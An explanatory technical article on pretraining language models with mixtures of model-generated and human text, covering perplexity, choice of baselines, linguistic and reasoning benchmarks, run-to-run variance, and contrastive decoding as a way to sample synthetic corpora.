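# Training language models on mixtures of model-generated and real text: effects on perplexity, reasoning and linguistic tasks

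## What is mixed, and what perplexity measures

A language model is a computer program that estimates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its estimates fit an enormous corpus of text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of the text in such a corpus. Now a good part of it is often synthetic text, which other language models have written. The model that writes the synthetic text is called the generator, and the model that trains on a mixture of synthetic and real (human-written) text is called the student. Whether synthetic text helps or hurts the student depends on the kind and amount used and, more than one might expect, on what one measures.

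### From tokens to perplexity

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, parts of words or single characters. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. With this vocabulary, the average token of English web text covers 4.84 bytes, or almost five letters.

During training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Repeating this step over trillions of tokens makes up most of pretraining, the long first stage of training. The step doesn't depend on who wrote the token or whether the sentence is true, so a wrong date in a synthetic encyclopedia article affects the parameters in the same way as a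 correct date in a real one.

To find out how well the model has learned, researchers set some text aside before training and measure the model's predictions on it. The usual measure is the validation loss, the average negative log-probability per token. For held-out tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn to the three tokens of a held-out text, its losses in base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or $2^2 = 4$, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Most papers use natural logarithms, which give an average loss of 1.386 and the same perplexity, $e^{1.386} = 4$. Lower perplexity is better, but no model can reach 1 on real text, because even a perfect predictor could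 not always tell which word a person would write next.

If the third probability is instead 1/1024, the losses become 1, 2 and 10 bits, the average rises to 4.33 bits, and this one token raises the perplexity fivefold, to about 20. Perplexity therefore rises sharply when a model assigns almost no probability to things people do write. This matters when the training text comes from a generator with a narrower range than its human sources.

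Papers use the terms "perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" loosely. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They call their measure perplexity but describe it as cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so a fall of 0.05 in natural-log loss lowers perplexity by about 5 percent, whatever its starting value.

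Two perplexities are comparable only if they are computed on the same held-out text, split into tokens the same way. Sirovatka and colleagues' tokenizer averages 4.84 bytes per token on English web text, and the one for Qwen 3, a family of Chinese open models, averages 4.64. Suppose two models, one with each tokenizer, assign the same total probability to a long English text. If the model with the Qwen tokenizer has a perplexity of 10, the other has a perplexity of about 11, only because its tokens are longer and each carries more of the uncertainty. The choice of held-out text also matters. Kang and colleagues used Wikipedia text and 14 English domains from The Pile, a public collection from 2020, but left out code and mathematics, so their perplexities would not have shown an improvement limited to code.

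A deeper limit is that perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) gave small models the opening of a story in which Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog, is told no, and asks for something else instead. A model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat. Both continuations are fluent English. Only a word or two shows whether the model made the inference, and such words hardly change the average over a long passage. So researchers add linguistic tests, which check grammar or word formation (for example, by having the model choose the grammatical sentence of a pair), and reasoning tests, which require inference, calculation or keeping track of changing facts.

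### What a generator writes

In the simplest case, a generator writes a document by repeatedly sampling a token from its own next-token probabilities and appending it to the text. Without further instructions, the document imitates the generator's training data.

In rephrasing, the generator rewrites an existing document in another style or format. Kang and colleagues had Mistral-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite web pages either as clear, well-organised prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions with answers. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) also tried tables, tutorials, FAQs and mathematical word problems. They class a prompt to extend a document in its existing style as rephrasing too, so rephrasing and continuation are not clearly separate. Translation is similar to rephrasing, since the content comes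 from a document and the wording from the generator.

To produce textbook-style text, the generator writes new instructional material from a topic or some keywords, without a source document. Kang and colleagues drew keywords from web pages and asked for chapters with definitions, worked examples and exercises, at about 450 tokens a chapter. TinyStories is a corpus of children's stories generated the same way. In a synthetic textbook, the generator supplies the facts as well as the sentences. When it rephrases a page, it can take the facts from what a person wrote, though it may garble them.

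The generator may be a stronger outside model or one trained on the same corpus as the student. In TinyStories, Eldan and Li used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write stories for students with fewer than 10 million parameters. Some of what these students learn is knowledge that the generator acquired from its own, far larger corpus, a transfer that researchers call distillation. In *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), the generator is instead a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, and a new student trains on its text alongside the original corpus. It is a puzzle why this should ever help, since everything the generator learned was already in the student's corpus. Gains in the two settings are therefore different findings, even when the numbers are similar.

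The mixing fraction a paper reports can differ from the synthetic share, which is the fraction of the student's training tokens that come from a generator. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the training program keeps two streams of documents and fills each training sequence from one or the other, and a "mixing fraction" sets how often it picks the synthetic stream. But that stream contains both the real documents and their rephrased versions. Real documents average 1,243 tokens and rephrased ones 708. With one rephrasing per document, generated text makes up only about 36 percent of the synthetic stream, so a mixing fraction of one half gives a synthetic share of about 18 percent. With eight rephrasings per document, the same setting gives about 41 percent.

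### Why people mix, and why they worry

One motive for using model-generated text is the limited supply of human text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the usefulness of repetition, and forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The open models of 2026 have not reached that limit. Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion, at most a fifteenth of the stock. Their developers mainly lack good text, or text in a particular language or field. NVIDIA used machine translation for 22 Indian languages because natural text is scarce in many of them and covers subjects unevenly, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

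The other motive is that a generator can spell out every step of an argument on request, which web pages seldom do. Textbook-style text is based on the hypothesis, as Kang and colleagues put it, that dense educational material teaches reasoning, coding and facts with less computation than diffuse web text does. This hypothesis is about performance on tests of ability, and it gives no particular reason to expect lower perplexity on ordinary web pages, which do not read like textbooks.

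However, generators make mistakes, and a model trained on their text learns those mistakes too. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4, who favour synthetic text, concede weak factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. Filters help, but the filter is often another language model. For twelve of the Indian languages, the same model translated the documents and graded the translations, and the NVIDIA team acknowledges that this may have biased the grades upward.

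Narrowness is harder to spot, because each document can be good on its own. Eldan and Li found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when simply asked for stories, wrote very repetitive ones even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. To vary the stories, they drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 words and required all three in each story. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers in that field, cites earlier work in which the uniformity of synthetic text led to overfitting and to models that followed instructions less well. The effect of narrowness on perplexity is less clear. Kang and colleagues found higher loss on words that were common in the test text but rare or missing in the training text. Yet unfiltered web text, which had the widest vocabulary of their corpora and matched the test text most closely,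 did not produce the best models.

Models can now be trained on other models' output without anyone planning it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a training corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70 percent of which comes from NVIDIA's public releases. Much of that is filtered web text and code written by people, but the releases also contain synthetic text from generators including Qwen3, DeepSeek, Microsoft's phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss (NVIDIA, 2026). Models trained on such text can pick up the generators' habits. When NVIDIA audited the synthetic text for its own post-training (the stages after pretraining), it found that some generators occasionally inserted nationalistic narratives, and it used keyword filters to remove the matching examples.

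### How the practice grew

Machine translation used model-generated training text before general language models did. In 2016, Rico Sennrich and colleagues published back-translation, in which a model translates real sentences from the target language back into the source language and the resulting pairs are added to the training data. The turning point for general language models was 2023, when TinyStories appeared in April and Microsoft's Phi models later brought textbook-style text into the pretraining of models meant for practical use. In May 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how models degrade when they train on the output of earlier models, which they named model collapse. *Nature* published a version of that work in July 2024. Also in 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced the rephrasing of web pages for pretraining, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models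 and datasets, released Cosmopedia, an open corpus of textbook-style text.

By April 2026, Niklaus and colleagues were calling synthetic data a standard component of training. They cite Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA web corpus for which the developers rephrased two trillion tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models: about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages, about 1 trillion in languages other than English and about 800 billion of code. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic pretraining corpus. Even SYNTH relies on human writing, because its generation started from some 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

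These totals count the tokens generated, and a student model may train on far fewer. The translation project for Indian languages produced 2.83 trillion tokens, but the training stage it served allotted only 10 billion to Indian-language text, synthetic and natural combined, which is less than half a percent of that output. If all 8 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens had gone into the 20-trillion-token mix behind Trinity Large, the synthetic share would be around 40 percent, but Sirovatka and colleagues do not report the actual share. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines filtered and synthetic web text into one category, which makes up about 49 percent of the first phase of pretraining and 38 percent of the second, and does not give the split between the two kinds of text.

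NVIDIA's public list of synthetic pretraining sets for that model includes entries totaling about 1.6 trillion tokens, plus some twenty with no stated size. Over a quarter of the 1.6 trillion tokens come from a single set of web pages containing code, which phi-4 helped to extract in clean form. Whether such pages still count as human writing depends on the definition, so two developers with the same corpus could honestly report different synthetic shares.

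The makers of the strongest models disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated its synthetic data, and lists reasoning, coding and fields with little specialised data among the uses of that data. Anthropic (2026) states that its Claude 5.5 models trained partly on synthetic data from other models. Neither company reports what share of the training data is synthetic or separates pretraining from the later stages, so evidence about the effects of mixing has to come from open models and from experiments small enough to run many times.

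## How to compare a mixture with real text alone

To find out whether synthetic text helps, a researcher trains at least two student models, one on the mixture and a baseline on real text alone. But the two can differ in more than the presence of synthetic text, and a reported gain over "real data" often means different things in different papers.

### Three baselines for one mixture

Suppose a team has 6 billion tokens of real text and 4 billion tokens of synthetic text, and trains a student model for one pass over all 10 billion. The table compares the student's loss with those of three possible baselines, using invented numbers.

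| Training text | Tokens processed | Held-out loss | Effect of the synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture: 6 billion real, 4 billion synthetic | 10 billion | 3.04 | |
| Baseline with fresh text: 10 billion real, each seen once | 10 billion | 3.00 | Looks harmful |
| Baseline with nothing added: 6 billion real | 6 billion | 3.10 | Looks helpful |
| Baseline with repeats: 6 billion real, then 4 billion of them again | 10 billion | 3.06 | Looks slightly helpful |

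All three comparisons use the same mixture and the same student. Compared with fresh real text, the synthetic tokens look harmful because each one replaced a new real token and taught the student less. Compared with the original real text alone, they lower perplexity by about 6 percent, but the student also trained for two thirds longer than that baseline, which may explain some of the gain. Repeating the real text so that the baseline trains for equally long removes this difference. The result then depends on how many times the baseline has already gone through its corpus, since each further pass teaches a model less.

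The right baseline for a mixture is the training the team could otherwise have done with real text alone. A developer with most of the web still unused could have trained on fresh text, while one working on a language with little written material could only have repeated the available text. A shorter run on real text alone is a weak baseline, because beating it shows only that adding the generated text is better than stopping early.

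Kang and colleagues use the baseline with fresh text. They compared synthetic shares of 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent at the same model size and token budget, up to 200 billion tokens. Their real text is unfiltered web pages, which are easier to beat than a filtered corpus. Niklaus and colleagues, who trained every student model on 21 billion tokens, show how much the quality of the baseline matters. A half-and-half mixture of educational web pages and tutorials rephrased from such pages scored 14.30 on their average of 12 tests. The educational pages alone scored 11.82, and DCLM, a web corpus filtered by other means, scored 13.77. The mixture's gain is therefore about 2.5 points over the educational pages but about 0.5 over DCLM.

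In *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, synthetic text replaces some of the repeated passes over the original corpus. Every student trains for 8,000 steps of 256 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The original corpus has only about 100 million tokens, so the baseline goes through it about 21 times. A student trained on 30 percent synthetic text goes through the original corpus about 15 times and the synthetic corpus about six times. If this student does better than the baseline, six passes over the synthetic text helped more than six additional passes over the original. That would not show that synthetic text can substitute for new real text.

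The baseline in this study also contains synthetic text. The researchers replaced the transcribed speech in the original corpus with about 40 million words of TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By word count, the corpus they call real is about 40 percent synthetic and the mixture is about 58 percent synthetic, so the experiment measures the effect of increasing the share of synthetic text.

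The study takes its word limit from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by early adolescence. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under the original rules, repeated passes over the same text did not count toward the limit. In the competition's Loose track, text from a generator trained only on the competition's corpus did not count either. Two entries could therefore stay within the same word limit and still differ widely in how long they trained.

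Even with equal budgets, the result of a comparison can depend on the order of training. In its account of the work by Niklaus and colleagues, Hugging Face compares DCLM with Nemotron-HQ-Synth, the rephrased part of NVIDIA's web corpus. When students trained on one or the other from the start, DCLM scored 13.77 and Nemotron-HQ-Synth 13.54. The team then used each corpus only for the last tenth of training, after a model had spent the first nine tenths on low-quality web pages. In this setup, Nemotron-HQ-Synth scored higher, with 12.35 against 11.80. The first gap is small enough to be chance, so the change is better read as a near tie becoming a clear lead than as a full reversal.

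### Which text to hold out

The most direct choice of evaluation text is text from the real corpus that the students train on. Loss on this text shows whether mixing made the student better or worse at predicting the kind of text the team already had. The test is demanding for the mixture when synthetic text replaces fresh real text, because the baseline trains entirely on text from the test distribution.

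Loss on other domains shows whether the student learned something more general. Kang and colleagues measured this by training on web pages and testing on Wikipedia and parts of The Pile. But one of their synthetic corpora consists of web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, so a student trained on it could predict Wikipedia better because it has learned more, or only because the corpus contains more sentences in that style.

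The least informative held-out text is text that resembles the generator's output. A student trained on a lot of such text will predict it well whatever else it has learned. Even a modest amount of it in the held-out set can hide worse performance on human writing. Suppose that three quarters of the held-out tokens are human writing and the rest resemble the generator's output. If mixing raises the loss on the human part by 0.02 and lowers it on the rest by 0.10, the average loss falls by 0.01 even though the student has become worse at predicting human writing.

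The contrastive-decoding study is vulnerable to this problem. Its held-out text draws evenly on the four sources of its corpus, one of which is TinyStories, and its main results give one perplexity for all four. A fall in that number could reflect better prediction of novels, subtitles and encyclopedia articles, better prediction of GPT's stories, or both. Separate losses for each source would show which, and would take almost no extra compute.

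### Why loss and test scores move apart

Most tests for language models are multiple choice, and the model's answer is taken to be the option it gives the highest probability. The score therefore depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with those of the wrong ones, whereas loss depends only on the probability of the text that occurs. Suppose a student gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the best wrong answer 0.08. After more training, these rise to 0.20 and 0.25. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69, a large improvement, but the student now gets the question wrong.

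The other cause is that tests differ from one another, and from ordinary prose, in style and subject. Niklaus and colleagues trained one student on web pages rated high for educational value and another on pages rated low, without rephrasing any of them. The educational pages raised the score on ARC, a test of school science, from 3.9 to 17.3, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likely next event in an everyday scene, from 9.0 to 7.5. No single loss can track two tests that move in opposite directions. A mixture that raises ARC and lowers HellaSwag may also do so because of what the synthetic text is about, rather than because a model wrote it.

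### Tests of grammar and word formation

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50 percent. As *BLiMP* (2019) explains, linguists wrote templates for 67 kinds of contrast, software generated 1,000 pairs for each, and crowd workers checked the labels. Templates keep the two sentences comparable in length and vocabulary, but they also produce many sentences with similar structures and implausible meanings, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out. Sentences average fewer than ten tokens, so BLiMP can't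 show whether a student stays grammatical over a paragraph.

BLiMP Supplement extends the format to questions and dialogue. For instance, after "Who did you visit?" the model should assign a higher probability to "I visited my aunt" than to "I visited a ladder". Random guessing again scores 50 percent. An error can reflect a problem with grammar, word meaning or connecting the reply to the question.

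WUG is named after an imaginary creature in a 1958 study of how children form plurals, but the version in the BabyLM suite tests how models form nouns from adjectives. Given an invented adjective such as "brillish", a model that has learned the English pattern should prefer "brillishness" to "brillishity". The model can't have memorised the answer because the word is new, and guessing between the two candidates would give 50 percent accuracy.

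### World knowledge, state tracking and human reading

EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) pairs a context with a plausible and an implausible statement. For example, if Tom has a hill on his left and turns around, the hill is now on his right. A model answers correctly if it assigns that statement a higher probability than the statement that the hill is still on his left, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

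In Entity Tracking, a model reads a description of what several boxes contain, followed by a series of changes to the contents. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) gives a typical instruction: "Move the contents of box A to box B." If box 1 holds a key and box 2 a cup, and someone moves the contents of box 1 to box 2 and then removes the cup, box 2 holds the key. The standard version has seven boxes and up to twelve changes, and the model writes out the contents of each box, according to *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024). Free answers have no fixed chance level, so that study compares its models with a strong random baseline. When a test suite offers candidate answers instead, chance accuracy is 20 percent with five candidates and 25 percent with four.

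Many boxes stay untouched throughout the passage, so a model only has to copy their opening description. A score that doesn't separate these cases is a poor measure of tracking. Such scores have misled researchers before. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), an early study found that one could read each entity's state from a model's internal activations, but later work showed that most of its accuracy came from trivial cases.

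Two further tests in the BabyLM suite have no right answers. They measure how well a model's expectations match those of human readers, who slow down at words they did not expect, such as the last one in "She stirred her tea with a ladder". Researchers first predict reading times from simple properties of each word, such as its length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisal, $-\log p$ of the word in its context, and record how much more of the variation they can explain:

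$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{with surprisal}} - R^2_{\text{without}}.$$

One test uses word-by-word reading times and the other uses eye movements. A useless model scores about zero, and even good scores are small. In the contrastive-decoding study, the baseline scored 1.8 percent on reading times and 3.9 percent on eye movements. These tests measure likeness to people rather than ability. Warstadt and colleagues report that one entrant in the first BabyLM Challenge found no correlation between models' benchmark scores and how well they predicted human reading data.

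### Tests for larger models

Larger students take tests that would defeat a model of BabyLM size. The examples below only illustrate each type of question.

| Test | Example | Scoring | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | A man pours batter into a hot pan. What happens next? | Choice of four endings | 25% |
| PIQA | To dry wet shoes, stuff them with newspaper or with damp towels? | Choice of two methods | 50% |
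| WinoGrande | "The vase did not fit in the drawer because the ___ was too big." Vase or drawer? | Choice of two words | 50% |
| ARC | Which conducts electricity best: copper, wood, rubber or glass? | Choice of, usually, four answers | About 25% |
| MMLU | An exam question in one of 57 subjects, such as which organ produces insulin | Choice of four answers | 25% |
| SQuAD | A paragraph about a bridge, then "When did it open?" | Match with a phrase in the paragraph | Near 0 |
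| DROP | A match report, then "How many more goals came in the second half than in the first?" | Match with a number, date or phrase | Near 0 |
| GSM8K | A baker sells 12 rolls at 50 cents and 3 cakes at 4 dollars. How much does she take in? | Match with the final number, 18 | Near 0 |

SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that can't be answered from the accompanying paragraph. These make up about half of its development set, so a model that always declines to answer scores about 50 percent.

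Chance levels apply only to accuracy, which not every paper reports. For DCLM, Niklaus and colleagues report 9.25 on HellaSwag and 3.90 on WinoGrande. These would be far worse than guessing if they were accuracies. The numbers are almost certainly low because they follow the evaluation method of Hugging Face's *FinePDFs*, where the main measure is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, normalised for the answer's length in tokens. Readers can use the scores to rank corpora within the study, but not to compare the models it trained with models elsewhere.

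### Which of these tests measure reasoning

Papers differ on which tests count as reasoning, and some of their labels are hard to defend. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation* classes BLiMP Supplement, EWoK, Entity Tracking and even WUG, a test of suffixes, as reasoning- and tracking-oriented. Niklaus and colleagues label two multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge as reasoning, and put GSM8K under mathematics and DROP under reading comprehension. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, sort 30 tests into knowledge, mathematics and code, with no category for reasoning.

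It is more useful to ask whether a model could find the answer without combining pieces of information. On GSM8K and DROP it mostly can't, because the answer is the result of a calculation or a comparison. ARC and MMLU contain some questions of this kind but many more that a model can answer from memory. In SQuAD the answer is already in the paragraph. HellaSwag and PIQA test knowledge of what usually happens, and WinoGrande and EWoK also require perhaps one step of inference. A higher average across all these benchmarks could come entirely from better recall.

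Researchers disagree about what Entity Tracking measures. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) summarizes the results on the boxes task: pretrained models have a limited ability to follow several changes, and training on code improves it considerably. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* argues that these results partly reflect the task, which is closer to solving a puzzle or running a program than to understanding a story. It reports that on natural narratives, models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities, and that models did better than people at sufficient scale. So if a synthetic corpus raises the score on boxes, the student may have become better at following a story, or only at following terse instructions.

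### Format, contamination and chance

A model can lose points for giving a correct answer in the wrong format. In the 2024 study of code pretraining, smaller models often departed from the requested format or left out some of the boxes. A greater danger for research on mixing is that synthetic text made up of questions with short answers can train a model in the test's format, raising its scores without any gain in knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues call this "benchmark-format alignment" and caution against mistaking it for better data. One remedy is to ask the same questions in another format. For *FinePDFs*, Hugging Face let models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. This method and scoring by the probability of the right answer ranked pairs of corpora in the same order in 91 percent of cases on ARC and 92 percent on MMLU. The agreement is reassuring, but those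 corpora consisted mainly of web pages and PDFs, not text written as questions and answers.

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, appear in the training text. Synthetic text can add to it, because a generator that saw the questions in its own training can reproduce them. Niklaus and colleagues searched for documents that share a run of ten tokens or words with a test item. They found 735 such documents per billion tokens in their rephrased text and 841 in the web pages it came from. These counts rule out wholesale copying, but they are weaker evidence against contamination in general, because rewording a page breaks up such runs even where the question and its answer survive. A generator trained only on the student's own corpus can't add a test question that the corpus did not already contain.

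Scores near chance make small differences look more meaningful than they are. One can rescale an accuracy $a$ by the chance level $c$ as

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The baseline in the contrastive-decoding study had 71.0 percent on BLiMP, which becomes 0.42, and 53.2 percent on EWoK, which becomes 0.06. On EWoK, the students have barely begun to do the task. Heineman and colleagues show what this does to decisions about training data. They took students of 150 million parameters, each trained on a different corpus, and checked whether their ranking matched that of students with a billion parameters. With accuracy on GSM8K, the small students ordered a pair of corpora correctly 46 percent of the time, about as often as a coin. With the log-probability of the right answer per byte of text, the figure was 77 percent. That measure ignores the wrong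 answers, however, and it may be especially sensitive to format.

Averaging over several tests also distorts the comparison. The contrastive-decoding study averages relative changes, so a rise in the eye-movement score from 3.85 to 4.31 counts as 12 percent, while a rise on BLiMP from 71.0 to 72.1 counts as only 1.5 percent, although it is more than twice as large in points. SQuAD has the most influence on the average that Niklaus and colleagues use, because its scores vary most. One of their formats gained 18.7 points on SQuAD, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the overall score.

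### How much a result varies between runs

Two students trained with the same recipe on the same text still end up different, because a random seed sets their initial parameters and the order of the documents. The usual error bar on a test score accounts only for the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, reran one recipe with only the seed changed and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from the choice of questions. If the same ratio held in pretraining, an error bar that included both sources would be about 1.7 times the usual one for a single run, and about 1.1 times for an average over ten runs.

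When a model draws its answers at random, its score varies between runs even without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine already trained models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer raises the score by more than 3 percentage points.

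Heineman and colleagues offer a way to judge a test before relying on it that takes little compute. They divide the spread of scores among different models by the fluctuation within one model over its last few checkpoints, both relative to the average score. For models with a billion parameters, this signal-to-noise ratio was 23.8 for SQuAD, 11.8 for HellaSwag, 9.8 for MMLU, 4.2 for PIQA and 1.2 for GSM8K. A difference on GSM8K between two small students is therefore close to meaningless. A test with fewer questions can be more reliable. When 16 of MMLU's subjects were chosen for their high ratio, they ranked corpora more reliably than the full test did.

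Niklaus and colleagues used one seed for their main runs, then checked the largest effect with 72 more runs across four student sizes and nine combinations of seeds. Adding synthetic tables raised the average score by around 5 points, which is too much to attribute to chance when the standard deviation was between 0.16 and 0.49. Many of the finer comparisons in the same paper, such as those between generators of different sizes, rely on single-seed differences of a few tenths of a point, which could be due to chance.

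The contrastive-decoding study trained ten students for each condition, more than most studies do. But its significance test resamples the test questions and not the students, so it can't show how ten new students would have done. The study also saved 16 checkpoints per student and, for each test, reported the one that scored highest on it. If the 16 scores varied independently around one true value, the highest would be about 1.8 standard deviations above it on average. Picking the best checkpoint inflates the baseline's scores too, but it favours whichever recipe's scores fluctuate more. On WUG, the baseline students averaged 66.9 percent at their best checkpoints, while the single checkpoint that the researchers picked for its all-round performance scored 57.5 percent.

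## How to sample the synthetic text: plain sampling and contrastive decoding

A generator assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a sampling rule uses them to pick one. The same generator can therefore produce quite different corpora under different sampling rules. In 2025, Jannek Ulm, Kevin Du and Vésteinn Snæbjarnarson compared several rules in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, using the same generator and training budget for each.

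### From one corpus to a mixture

The experiment starts from about 100 million words: 39.7 million from TinyStories, 27.4 million from old books on Project Gutenberg, 17.7 million from film and television subtitles, and 14.9 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Of these, 90.5 million are for training and 8.9 million for measuring perplexity. The remaining 600,000 provide the openings that the generator continues.

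Ulm and colleagues first train ten baseline models of about 100 million parameters each, differing only in random seed. They take the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity from each run, compare these ten on the full set of tests, and keep the one with the best average rank. This checkpoint, from step 2,500 of its run, is the "good model" that generates all the synthetic text. Because test scores helped to select it, the tests are not wholly independent of the synthetic text, but this gives no sampling rule an obvious advantage.

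The good model then generates eight continuations, of up to 400 tokens each, for each of about 30,400 reserved 20-token openings. This produces 243,200 short documents with at most 97 million new tokens, or 102 million including the openings. Because the openings come from reserved text, the generator can't reproduce the rest of a passage it has memorised. Each sampling rule produces its own corpus of this size.

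New student models with the same architecture as the generator start from random parameters and train on the mixture. Each training step uses 256 sequences, about 179 from the original corpus and 77 from the synthetic one. A sequence has 1,024 tokens, so a synthetic sequence contains pieces of at least three documents. When a corpus runs out, the software shuffles it, cuts it into sequences at new places and starts again. It does the same for the baseline.

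### Plain sampling and ways to cut off the tail

Suppose the text so far is "Mia's scarf was in the drawer, so she opened the". The good model gives "door" a probability of 50 percent, "drawer" 30, "window" 15, "book" 4 and all other words together 1.

Plain sampling draws the next word with exactly these probabilities, so the resulting text has the statistics of the generator's predictions, including its mistakes. The weakness of this method is that it sometimes draws from the long tail of unlikely words. If that tail had a total probability of one percent at every position, a continuation of 400 tokens would contain about four words from it, and the generator would have to continue from each of them.

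Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Ulm and colleagues test k values of 50, 100 and 200, and p values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97.

A plausibility mask sets the cut-off relative to the most likely token. After the preceding text $x_{<i}$, it keeps every token $x$ that satisfies

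$$p_{\text{good}}(x \mid x_{<i}) \ \ge\ \alpha \, \max_w \, p_{\text{good}}(w \mid x_{<i}).$$

The experiment sets α to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to be kept. The number of tokens kept therefore depends on how concentrated the generator's probability distribution is. No other token can pass if the top token has more than 91 percent of the probability, while up to about 190 others can pass if it has 5 percent.

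In the example, the threshold is 5 percent, so the mask removes "book" and every less likely word, leaving three words. Top-p at 0.90 happens to keep the same three.

| Next word | Good model (plain sampling) | Top-k, k = 2 | Mask only | Bad model | Contrastive decoding, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 50% | 62.5% | 53% | 60% | 22% |
| drawer | 30% | 37.5% | 32% | 15% | 52% |
| window | 15% | 0 | 16% | 15% | 26% |
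| book | 4% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| all others | 1% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 |

### The contrastive score

The last two columns of the table bring in a second, worse model. Contrastive decoding gives each token that passes the mask the score

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{good}}(x \mid x_{<i}) - \lambda \log p_{\text{bad}}(x \mid x_{<i}),$$

and then samples with probabilities proportional to $e^{s(x)}$. The number λ sets how strongly the bad model counts. With λ at 1, as in the experiment, each token's weight is its probability under the good model divided by its probability under the bad one. The weights here are 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 for "door", 0.30/0.15 = 2 for "drawer" and 0.15/0.15 = 1 for "window". Dividing each by their sum, 3.83, gives 22, 52 and 26 percent.

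If the bad model is an earlier checkpoint of the good one, the ratio is above 1 for tokens that became more likely during training. In the example, even a weak model can learn from word frequencies that "door" is a common thing to open, but predicting "drawer" requires the first half of the sentence. The contrast turns a preference for "door" into a preference for "drawer", and the hope is that a student trained on millions of such choices will pay more attention to context. However, the contrast also raises "window" from 16 percent with the mask alone to 26 percent, though it fits the sentence no better than "door" does.

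### From inference to training data

Contrastive decoding began as a way to get better text from an already trained model. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) paired OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the "expert"), with the 125-million-parameter model from the same family (the "amateur"). Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so text that is much more probable under the large model than under the small one should contain less of both. The method searched for the continuation with the highest total score, keeping the five best partial texts at each step, and did not sample tokens at random.

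The mask is needed because the ratio of expert to amateur probability can be high for tokens that make no sense. In one example, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion. The amateur's probability was about 37,000 times smaller, so without the mask "NetMessage" would have ranked above every sensible word. The ratio also undervalues obvious continuations. After "unic", both models gave the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 99 percent, so its ratio was almost exactly 1. The mask corrects this by removing every other candidate when the expert is that confident.

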